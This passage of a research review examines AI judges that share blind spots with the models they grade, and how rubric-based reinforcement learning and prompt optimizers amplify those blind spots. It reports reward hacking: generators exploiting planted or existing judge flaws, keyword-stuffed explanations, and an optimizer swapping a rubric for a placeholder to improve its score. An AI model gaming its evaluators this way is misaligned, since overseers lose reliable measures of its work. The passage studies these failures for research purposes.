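| Author of both revisions | Cases | Gemini-3.1-Pro as judge | The author as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 574 | 80.8% | 67.6% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 205 | 54.6% | 54.4% |

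Qwen3-8B was wrong about its own revisions 1.7 times as often as the stronger judge. It is a weaker judge in general and was also judging its own work, so the difference combines both effects. In the second row, the stronger judge, Gemini-3.1-Pro, was no better than the author, Gemini-3-Flash. Gemini-3-Flash corrects most faults by itself, so the remaining ones are hard, and they were apparently about as hard for Gemini-3.1-Pro. Both models come from Google, so their training may also have left them with the same gaps.

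In another comparison, Gemini-3-Flash judged revisions written by Qwen3-8B. It was right 87.7 percent of the time on faults that it had been able to correct unaided, but 72.2 percent of the time on faults for which it had needed feedback. A preference for its own style can't explain this 15.5-point gap, because it wrote none of the revisions. The gap could arise because some faults are hard for both models, or because Gemini-3-Flash lacks relevant knowledge.

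An AI judge also decided which revisions had removed the fault. On the planted faults, its decisions agreed well with human checks, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On replies from real conversations, the kappa was only 0.24, so the results there, where the stronger judge chose the right revision in 34 and 54 percent of cases, are much less reliable.

### Shared difficulty, shared training or a taste for one's own style

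The firm's judge might pass the promise of payment within three days for several reasons. The messages that prompt the promise may be hard for any model, or the firm's own labels may be wrong. The generator and judge may both have learned from web pages on which refunds usually take three days. Or the judge may favour replies that read like its own. Rao and Callison-Burch say that their data can't separate explanations like these, and most of the other results have the same limitation.

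Shared difficulty is the easiest explanation to test. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes comparing a judge's preference for its own wrong answer with its preference for a wrong answer to the same question from another model of similar ability. This comparison changes only the author of the answer, not the difficulty of the question.

In the earlier example with hard and easy refund messages, difficulty alone led the judge to pass 52 percent of the generator's wrong replies. The judge would also have passed 52 percent of the wrong replies from an unrelated model that failed on the same messages. If it had passed only 40 percent of the unrelated model's wrong replies, the 12-point difference would have to come from something the judge and the generator share.

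Having a person reword the replies would help show how much each cause contributes to those 12 points. If the judge still passes the three-day promise after the rewording, it probably accepts the claim itself, which points to training. If it starts to reject the promise, it was responding to style. Faulty labels need a separate check against a better source, such as the firm's payment records.

Researchers call the third possibility self-preference. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines it as a model favouring its own outputs over texts by people or other models. The paper separates this from self-recognition, a model's ability to identify its own texts, and a model can do one without the other. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) summarizes other research that connects self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a model finds a text. If judges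 favour text they find predictable, they should also favour text from other models that write similarly.

A judge's preference for its own answers is weak evidence of bias, because those answers may be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that much of the self-preference of capable models is legitimate for this reason. Harmful self-preference, in which a judge favours its own worse answer, occurred mostly on questions the judge had answered badly. Stronger models gave fewer bad answers, but favoured their own answers more when those answers were bad. Writing out a long chain of reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference. In Kohli's panel, however, reasoning made the judges' errors more alike and lowered the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.94. Reasoning may therefore make a judge less likely to favour its own mistakes without making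 it more independent of other judges.

Studies commonly control for answer quality in two ways. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a trusted reference score from the score a judge gives its own answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares a judge's ranking of its own medical answer with outside judges' rankings of the same answer, and finds that every judge ranked its own answer higher than the others did. Revealing who wrote each answer made the bias slightly smaller, so hiding the names does not remove it. Comparing rankings of the same answer rules out real differences in quality, but a judge that treats a false medical claim as true will still overrate its own answer for containing it, whatever the style.

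### Résumés written and screened by the same model

Résumé screening comes closer to isolating style, because two résumés can describe the same career in different words. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that language models consistently preferred résumés they had written to equivalent ones written by people, even after controlling for content quality. The preference was stronger in larger models, perhaps because they are more sensitive to their own style. An applicant who used the same model as the employer would have an advantage unrelated to the job.

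To study what happens when many employers use language models, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate real résumés against job descriptions and had people rate a sample for comparison. The differences between the models' ratings and the human ones were strongly correlated, at about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies. The researchers also simulated a market of 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model and interviewing the top quarter of applicants. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 percent if the firms had ranked applicants at random.

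That contrast overstates the harm, because twenty firms that all ranked the same applicants perfectly for the same job would turn down the same 75 percent. The correlation between the models' errors is the better evidence, although measuring it means treating human ratings of a subjective question as the truth.

### When the judge does catch the mistake

A judge doesn't have to share the generator's limits. In the first row of the revision experiment, replacing the small model with a stronger judge removed two fifths of the errors. Checking a reply can also be easier than writing one. Someone with access to the payment records can check a promised date in seconds without knowing how to write a good support reply. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed Gemini-3.1-Pro an original reply next to its corrupted version, it preferred the original in 96.6 to 99.4 percent of cases, depending on the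 type of fault.

Answering and judging may also be more separate abilities than the revision experiment suggests. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models answer questions and then judge weaker models' answers to the same questions. For each judge, they measured the correlation between answering a question correctly and judging the weaker model's answer correctly, controlling for whether that answer was right. In the main results, 25 of 33 correlations were below 0.3 and none exceeded 0.5. A model that can't answer a question may therefore still notice that another model's answer is wrong.

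The judges tended to approve answers, and often passed wrong answers to questions they could answer themselves. On a broad set of academic questions, the share of answers they marked as correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. On writing tasks, the gap was 23 to 36 points.

Lin and colleagues then gave each judge its own answer as a reference, which raised the correlations by 0.35 on average. On the academic questions, it improved the verdicts of judges that could answer more than about half of them. But a judge that relies on its own answer behaves more like the judges in Kim and colleagues' experiment, which pass a wrong answer whenever they would have given it too.

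Goel and colleagues accept that checking can be easier than producing, but they suspect that similarity still matters because a judge may share the generator's stylistic preferences. The type of mistake also matters a lot. One judge almost always spotted a planted fault when it could compare the faulty reply with the original. The same judge chose the right revision only 54.6 percent of the time when the fault was one that Gemini-3-Flash had failed to correct unaided. A firm that tests its judge by inserting wrong dates into good refund replies could therefore get excellent results from a judge that would still approve the three-day promise.

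## Generators optimized against an AI judge

Training a generator on an AI judge's verdicts is a directed search for outputs that the judge passes, and it makes those outputs more common. They include some of the mistakes the generator already makes, because the two models share a blind spot.

In the earlier refund example, 70 percent of drafts were correct, and the judge passed 95 percent of those. It also passed all of the 18 percent that falsely promised payment within three days, and rejected the remaining 12 percent. Suppose the firm now trains the generator in rounds, each time on the replies that passed, so that the share of each kind of reply grows or shrinks according to its pass rate. After one round, 79 percent of replies are correct, and the training appears to be working. The share of correct replies then falls, because the judge rejects one in twenty of them and none of the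 false promises. False promises make up just over half of the output after 27 rounds and 77 percent after 50. By then the overall pass rate has risen from 84.5 percent to almost 99 percent.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

Developers often give the judge a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for a particular prompt. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is

total weight of the criteria marked as met / total weight of all criteria.

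A refund rubric might give 5 points for saying when the money will arrive, 3 for a friendly tone and 2 for naming a contact. A friendly reply that promises the money within three days but names no contact earns 8 of the 10 points, or 0.8. A judge with access to the payment records would reject that promise and give 0.3.

The 2026 training studies discussed here all use a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each group of replies to the same prompt, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

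Researchers check how much of a rising reward reflects better replies by having a stronger judge from another company grade the same replies against the same rubric. Any gap between the two scores must come from differences between the judges. Using an unrelated judge makes shared errors less likely than in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but a false promise that both judges accept still doesn't show up in the gap.

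### How the gap grows during training

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using one of two AI judges to score its replies. They compared the judges with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On replies the model wrote before this training, the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria. The stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92 percent of both.

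Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The starting levels are hard to interpret. A borderline criterion can switch from unmet to met just because the generator words its next reply differently, and judges probably err most on borderline criteria. The rise under the weaker judge is better evidence. It might partly mean that real improvements were running out, but the weaker judge's score also kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off.

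Results on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, support this. The score of the generator trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the generator trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end. Generator size made little difference. When the generator had 14 or 32 billion parameters, the share of wrong credits under GPT-4o-mini on medical questions again started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

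Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits by type. In 36 percent of them, the criterion required several things and the reply included only some. In 35 percent, the judge gave credit for something the reply didn't state. In the other 29 percent, the reply was on the right topic but didn't make the required point.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two judges' errors fell into each category in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as evidence that the weaknesses are common to rubric grading in general, not specific to one model. But both judges come from OpenAI, and another OpenAI model wrote the descriptions from which the categories came, so judges from other companies would have been a better test.

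They also looked for a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They gave the generator the rubric, sampled ten replies per prompt, and measured how much less probability the generator assigned to those replies without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the generator learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end of training. A developer could therefore use it to decide when to stop training, but it wouldn't reveal a shared blind spot. If the generator makes the three-day promise even when given the rubric, the difference shrinks as it learns to make that promise without the rubric, just as it would for a real improvement.

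### What a better judge leaves unsolved

Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse replies if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare medical replies from before and after training with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained generator on 86 percent of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained generator on 78 percent when it did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.1 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9.

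About 90 percent of the weight in these rubrics rewards a reply for containing something. Less than 9 percent depends on whether its claims are true or whether it avoids something undesirable. A generator can therefore raise its score by adding material, and the replies became longer and made more incorrect claims. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this correlation doesn't prove the weighting caused these changes.

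The preference without a rubric also comes from only three language models, and some patients might want the longer answer. The fall in factual correctness is harder to justify. The refund rubric above has the same gap, since it awards points for naming a date even if the date is false.

A stronger judge still reduced the loss in overall quality. In the medical runs, quality fell 2.3 points with the weaker judge and about 1 point with the stronger one. In the science runs, it fell 1.7 points with the weaker judge and 0.3 points with the stronger one.

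### Leaving out part of the rubric at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline and an attempt to prevent it. The researchers trained Qwen3 generators with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, graded the generators' replies to questions from other sources. With the 8-billion-parameter generator on medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first. Claude's peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72 percent. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points.

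On science questions, Claude's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. By then every reply ran to the length limit and much of the text was repeated headings and placeholder lists, so a quirk of the second judge probably doesn't explain the decline.

Rubric dropout removes a random part of the rubric from the reward at each training step. The reward uses the same reduced rubric for all replies to a prompt, so their scores remain comparable. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter generator's average scores over steps 400 to 600 in percent, and the gap in points.

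| Share of criteria left out | Medical: Claude's score | Medical: gap | Science: Claude's score | Science: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 40.3 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 38.7 | 56.8 | 29.9 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 38.4 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Without dropout, Claude's science score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. With half of the criteria left out, it had fallen 16.4 points from a peak of about the same height. For the smallest generator on medical questions, leaving out half of the criteria didn't change Claude's average score, and the gap grew slightly. In the 8-billion-parameter medical run, leaving out 60 percent did a little worse than no dropout.

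Yang and colleagues suggest that dropout works by making a reply's lead less reliable when it depends on a single criterion. For example, two replies might each lead the average reply by 4 points, one through a single criterion worth 4 and the other through four criteria worth 1 each. If each criterion has an even chance of being left out, both lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation is 2 points for the first reply and 1 for the second. The first therefore gives a noisier training signal. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. It would explain why dropout only slowed the decline, since the full and reduced rubrics favour the same replies on average.

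The method works less well if several criteria reward the same thing. If three criteria repeat one requirement, leaving out a random half of the criteria removes all three only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried leaving out similar criteria together, which removes the requirement half the time. This raised Claude's score further on both subjects and at every model size. Neither version changes the judge, so a false promise that makes a reply look clear, helpful and reassuring will still earn points on whichever of those criteria remain.

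### Which flaws a generator finds

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known flaws in a judge to see when a generator would find them during training. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B graded each reply against the rubric. A second copy added a bonus of 0.5 if the reply had a particular feature: certain words, a blessing, praise for itself or a special format. The researchers could therefore separate the bonus from the rest of the score. They tested each feature with a 4-billion-parameter generator on instruction-following tasks and health questions.

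The generator exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations, starting between steps 68 and 478. On both kinds of task, it started sooner with features that had been associated with good answers during the first 60 steps. On the instruction-following tasks, for example, the odds of a reply containing the favoured words were 1.09 times as high for successful replies as for unsuccessful ones, and exploitation began at step 116. For self-praise, the ratio was 0.53, and exploitation began at step 478.

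Training on health questions raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without the self-praise bonus, but lowered it to 36.1 with the bonus. The rubric score came from the same judge model, so any errors in the judge that were not deliberately planted would not show up in the score.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the generator never exploited the other two flaws because it rarely produced the features in question. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested that idea directly, using flaws that judges already had. Some judges of maths answers accept a lone opening brace as correct, or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. Lyu and colleagues predicted which of 14 such patterns a generator would exploit first from what they call exposure:

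exposure = replies per training step × share of replies with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts.

Suppose the firm trains on 256 refund replies per step. If 5 percent contain the three-day promise and the judge accepts 60 percent of those, about 7.7 replies with the promise are rewarded per step. A reply that imitates a system message and declares itself correct might pass 95 percent of the time. But if the generator writes such a reply only once in 100,000, one is rewarded only about once in 400 steps, even though the judge is more likely to accept it.

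The generator, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced the patterns on its own in only 19 of 174,760 replies, so Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned it on examples of them. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the fine-tuning data. They varied each pattern's share between starting models, so that a pattern common in one was rare in another.

The 36 main runs used seven judges, and exploitation occurred in 12 runs. In those 12, the pattern that took hold first always had the highest exposure. It had the highest acceptance rate in only six and was the generator's most frequent pattern in only two. In six further runs, the researchers planted two patterns, chosen so that the one with higher exposure had either a lower acceptance rate or a lower frequency. The pattern with higher exposure took hold first in all six.

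The most informative run is the control, in which Lyu and colleagues trained a generator without planted patterns against a judge that accepted the brace on 63 percent of problems and "Thought process:" on 61 percent. Over 300 steps, only 5 of the generator's 76,800 samples were replies of any of the 14 kinds, and it never learned to exploit the judge. Those five replies could have earned at most five rewards, whereas in the main runs with exploitation, a pattern had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before it took hold.

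Training therefore amplifies flaws that the generator already reaches. The danger depends less on how many gaps a judge has than on how far they overlap with the generator's habits, and in a shared blind spot they overlap by definition. The judge in the control run was 97.9 percent accurate on a standard test, compared with 93.3 percent for the model it came from. Yet with planted patterns and hard problems, generators exploited that judge in all three runs and the original model in only one.

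The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted exploitation almost as well as exposure did. Lyu and colleagues found that exposure ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 97 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for the acceptance rate. In these runs, generators never exploited a judge that accepted almost none of the patterns, however often they produced those patterns.

For a flaw to spread, replies containing it must also pass the judge more often than the generator's other replies, because GRPO compares each reply with its group. One predicted pattern failed to spread when the judge accepted it 30 percent of the time and the generator's ordinary output 26 percent of the time. Exposure before training predicts only the first exploit. Once that exploit takes hold, new replies are compared with it, and a pattern that the judge accepts more often can replace it, as happened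 in several runs.

Difficulty decides how much each reward counts. If a share q of a group of eight replies passes, a passing reply lies

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

standard deviations above the group's average. That is 1.9 when 20 percent pass and 0.7 when 64 percent pass. All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, although these also came from somewhat different sources than the easy ones. In the earlier refund example, the hard messages were also the ones on which generator and judge most often failed together, so a shared blind spot may be concentrated exactly where training amplifies it most.

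The planted patterns are odd strings that few generators write spontaneously, whereas the wrong credits that Mahmoud and colleagues counted needed no planting, because any generator sometimes answers only half of a question. But 300 steps with one small model can't show that a rare flaw is safe. Lyu and colleagues warn that larger models may find patterns outside their list. A generator that can work out how its judge grades might also not have to find a flaw by chance.

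### What a generator inherits from its judge

Judges also reject good replies, and training can turn a few such rejections into a general rule. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, analysed 814 training runs in which Llama and Qwen generators with 7 to 8 billion parameters learned to answer short factual questions. An accepted answer received a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. With lenient judges, the generators learned to answer everything, so Yue and Vance also raised the score an answer needed to be accepted. At the strictest setting, judges accepted only 35 percent of the untrained generator's answers.

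Of the 750 training questions in one set, 17 asked for the capital of a former state, such as Yugoslavia. Llama could answer 12 of these correctly, but a strict judge rejected 11 of those correct answers. After training, Llama replied "I don't know" to 98 percent of the 187 other such questions it had previously answered correctly. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it still gave the right capital for 94 percent of the questions it had refused.

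Yue and Vance tested whether twelve verdicts could do this by replacing the judge with a fixed list of verdicts copied from another judge, in which they changed only those twelve. The table shows the share of the other former capitals that each generator then refused.

| Rejected answers, out of twelve | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

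The generators also became stricter than their judges. At the strictest setting, Llama refused 62 to 95 percent of the former capitals that its own judge would have accepted. Overall accuracy and refusal rates didn't reveal this loss, because they were similar to those after training with equally strict random rejections.

When a judge accepted a wrong answer, the generator memorized it for that question, but only 9 percent of the effect carried over to new questions. Errors spread more when they depended on a visible feature of the question or the reply. Rewarding long answers carried over at 67 percent, and rejecting certain types of question at 77 to 87 percent. Wrong answers that all the judges accepted carried over at 26 percent, largely because they shared a form or a type of question.

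The judge's correct knowledge didn't carry over much to new questions either. Training with the answer key or a far stronger judge corrected about one more answer in a hundred on those questions.

On this evidence, an error like the three-day promise would spread because it is a recognizable feature of a reply. A judge that wrongly accepted one customer's order number would do little harm beyond that message. But Yue and Vance studied only short factual answers, and they limited how far training could move the generators. In one attempt with a task about refusing requests, the judges' rejections didn't cluster by category, so it is unclear whether the result holds for longer replies.

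### Rewriting instructions to suit a judge

The same thing can happen without training the generator. In the loops that Hu and Tang studied, a fixed rule marked the answers, so the error was measurement noise. If an AI judge marks the answers, a loop that rewrites instructions can also find the judge's systematic errors.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of optimizing AI systems against an AI judge for contract review, legal compliance and code assessment. In one case, the judge compared the system's explanations with those of human reviewers and gave too much weight to certain keywords. The optimizer rewrote the system's instructions so that every explanation began with a stock passage full of those keywords. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system got no better at finding defects. Held-out test items would not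 have exposed this systematic error.

Wahi's system also used fixed mechanical checks that could overrule an AI reviewer's approval. They blocked or reversed 13 changes in about fifty iterations. Six of these were reversed because the pass rate fell. That check can't catch an edit like the keyword passage, which raised the pass rate.

A loop that rewrites the judge's instructions can also overfit. Wahi tuned a judge of code quality on 15 software directories until it matched the reference score exactly on 80 percent of them. With the same instructions, it matched the reference score on 51.9 percent of the full suite of 54. If the 54 include the 15, as Wahi's description suggests, the judge matched 12 of the 15 tuning directories but only 16 of the other 39, or 41 percent. However, people scored only the 15, and a model tuned to match their scores labelled the rest, so part of the drop may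 reflect the different labels.

Four rounds of changes to the judge's rubric left it with 23 to 25 matches out of 54, no better than the 25 it started with. Making the judge write its reasons before its score then raised the number to 28. Wahi treats this as the one reliable gain, but it is only three more matches than the starting version, and the best of six attempts will look good partly by luck.

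In an early prototype, the optimizer replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program could then no longer read the judge's output and silently recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. Because 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's real scores had been, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the prototype adopted the placeholder.

This is a field report by one practitioner, based on single runs of suites with 9 to 100 cases. It shows that these failures happen in practice but not how often.

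### Several evaluators instead of one

The usual remedy is to use several evaluators, in the hope that if one overrates a reply, the others won't. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested this with five reward models trained on the same data from different random starting points. The paper compared three ways of combining their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance of the scores.

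Suppose a refund reply promises early payment, and some of the five models overrate it by 3 points while the others score it correctly. The table shows the error left in the combined score after a penalty of half the variance.

| Models that overrate the reply | Average | Lowest score | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 4 of 5 | 2.4 | 0 | 1.7 |
| 5 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

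Using the lowest of the five models' scores is safe as long as one model judges the reply correctly. If all five make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to detect, and no method of combining their scores helps.

Coste and colleagues used a larger reward model as the gold standard, as Gao and colleagues had done. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws, the gold score didn't fall when they selected answers by the ensemble's lowest score or with the variance penalty. With a quarter of the training labels reversed, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75 percent over a single reward model, but averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimization.

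In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimization on their own but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final quality. One likely reason the two kinds of search differ is that training moves the generator much further than 12,500 draws can, so it is more likely to reach replies that all five models overrate.

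As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model also supplied the labels, so the test couldn't reveal mistakes that all five reward models would learn from the same human annotators.

Eisenstein and colleagues similarly concluded in 2023 that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Yue and Vance cite both papers for the explanation that ensemble members share errors.

The nine-judge panel in Kohli's study was equivalent to only about two independent votes, even though judges from different companies should share fewer errors than copies of one model. Yue and Vance show that such shared errors can also affect generators trained against a mixed jury. They combined five judges from different developers by majority vote and set the jury to accept 35 percent of the untrained generator's answers. The jury told right answers from wrong ones better than any of its members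 did, but it rejected eleven of the twelve former capitals that decided the outcome for Qwen and ten of the twelve for Llama. The trained generators refused 85 and 95 percent of the other former capitals, about as many as after training with a single strict judge.

The jury's strictness was part of the problem. A more lenient version would have rejected only two of the twelve answers for Qwen and four for Llama, but Yue and Vance didn't train a generator with it. A jury's greater accuracy might therefore still be useful if it lets developers use a more lenient standard.

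They also tried removing the judge. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the generator. If at least 20 agreed, that answer became the key, and otherwise only "I don't know" earned a reward. Averaged over six combinations of generator and question set, the results were within 0.2 points of training with the real answer key on a 100-point scale, although a generator that grades itself might seem to be the worst case of a shared blind spot. The generators refused only about a tenth of the former capitals.

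The method depends on the generator being right when its answers agree. On one set of trivia questions, Qwen's answers reached 50% accuracy only when 29 of the 32 samples matched. With the threshold at 20 matching samples, training rewarded many confident mistakes, and the result was 3.4 points worse than training with the answer key. A threshold of 27 closed the gap, but finding the right threshold requires some questions with known answers. If the refund generator promised payment within three days in most of its samples, training would treat that promise as the correct answer.
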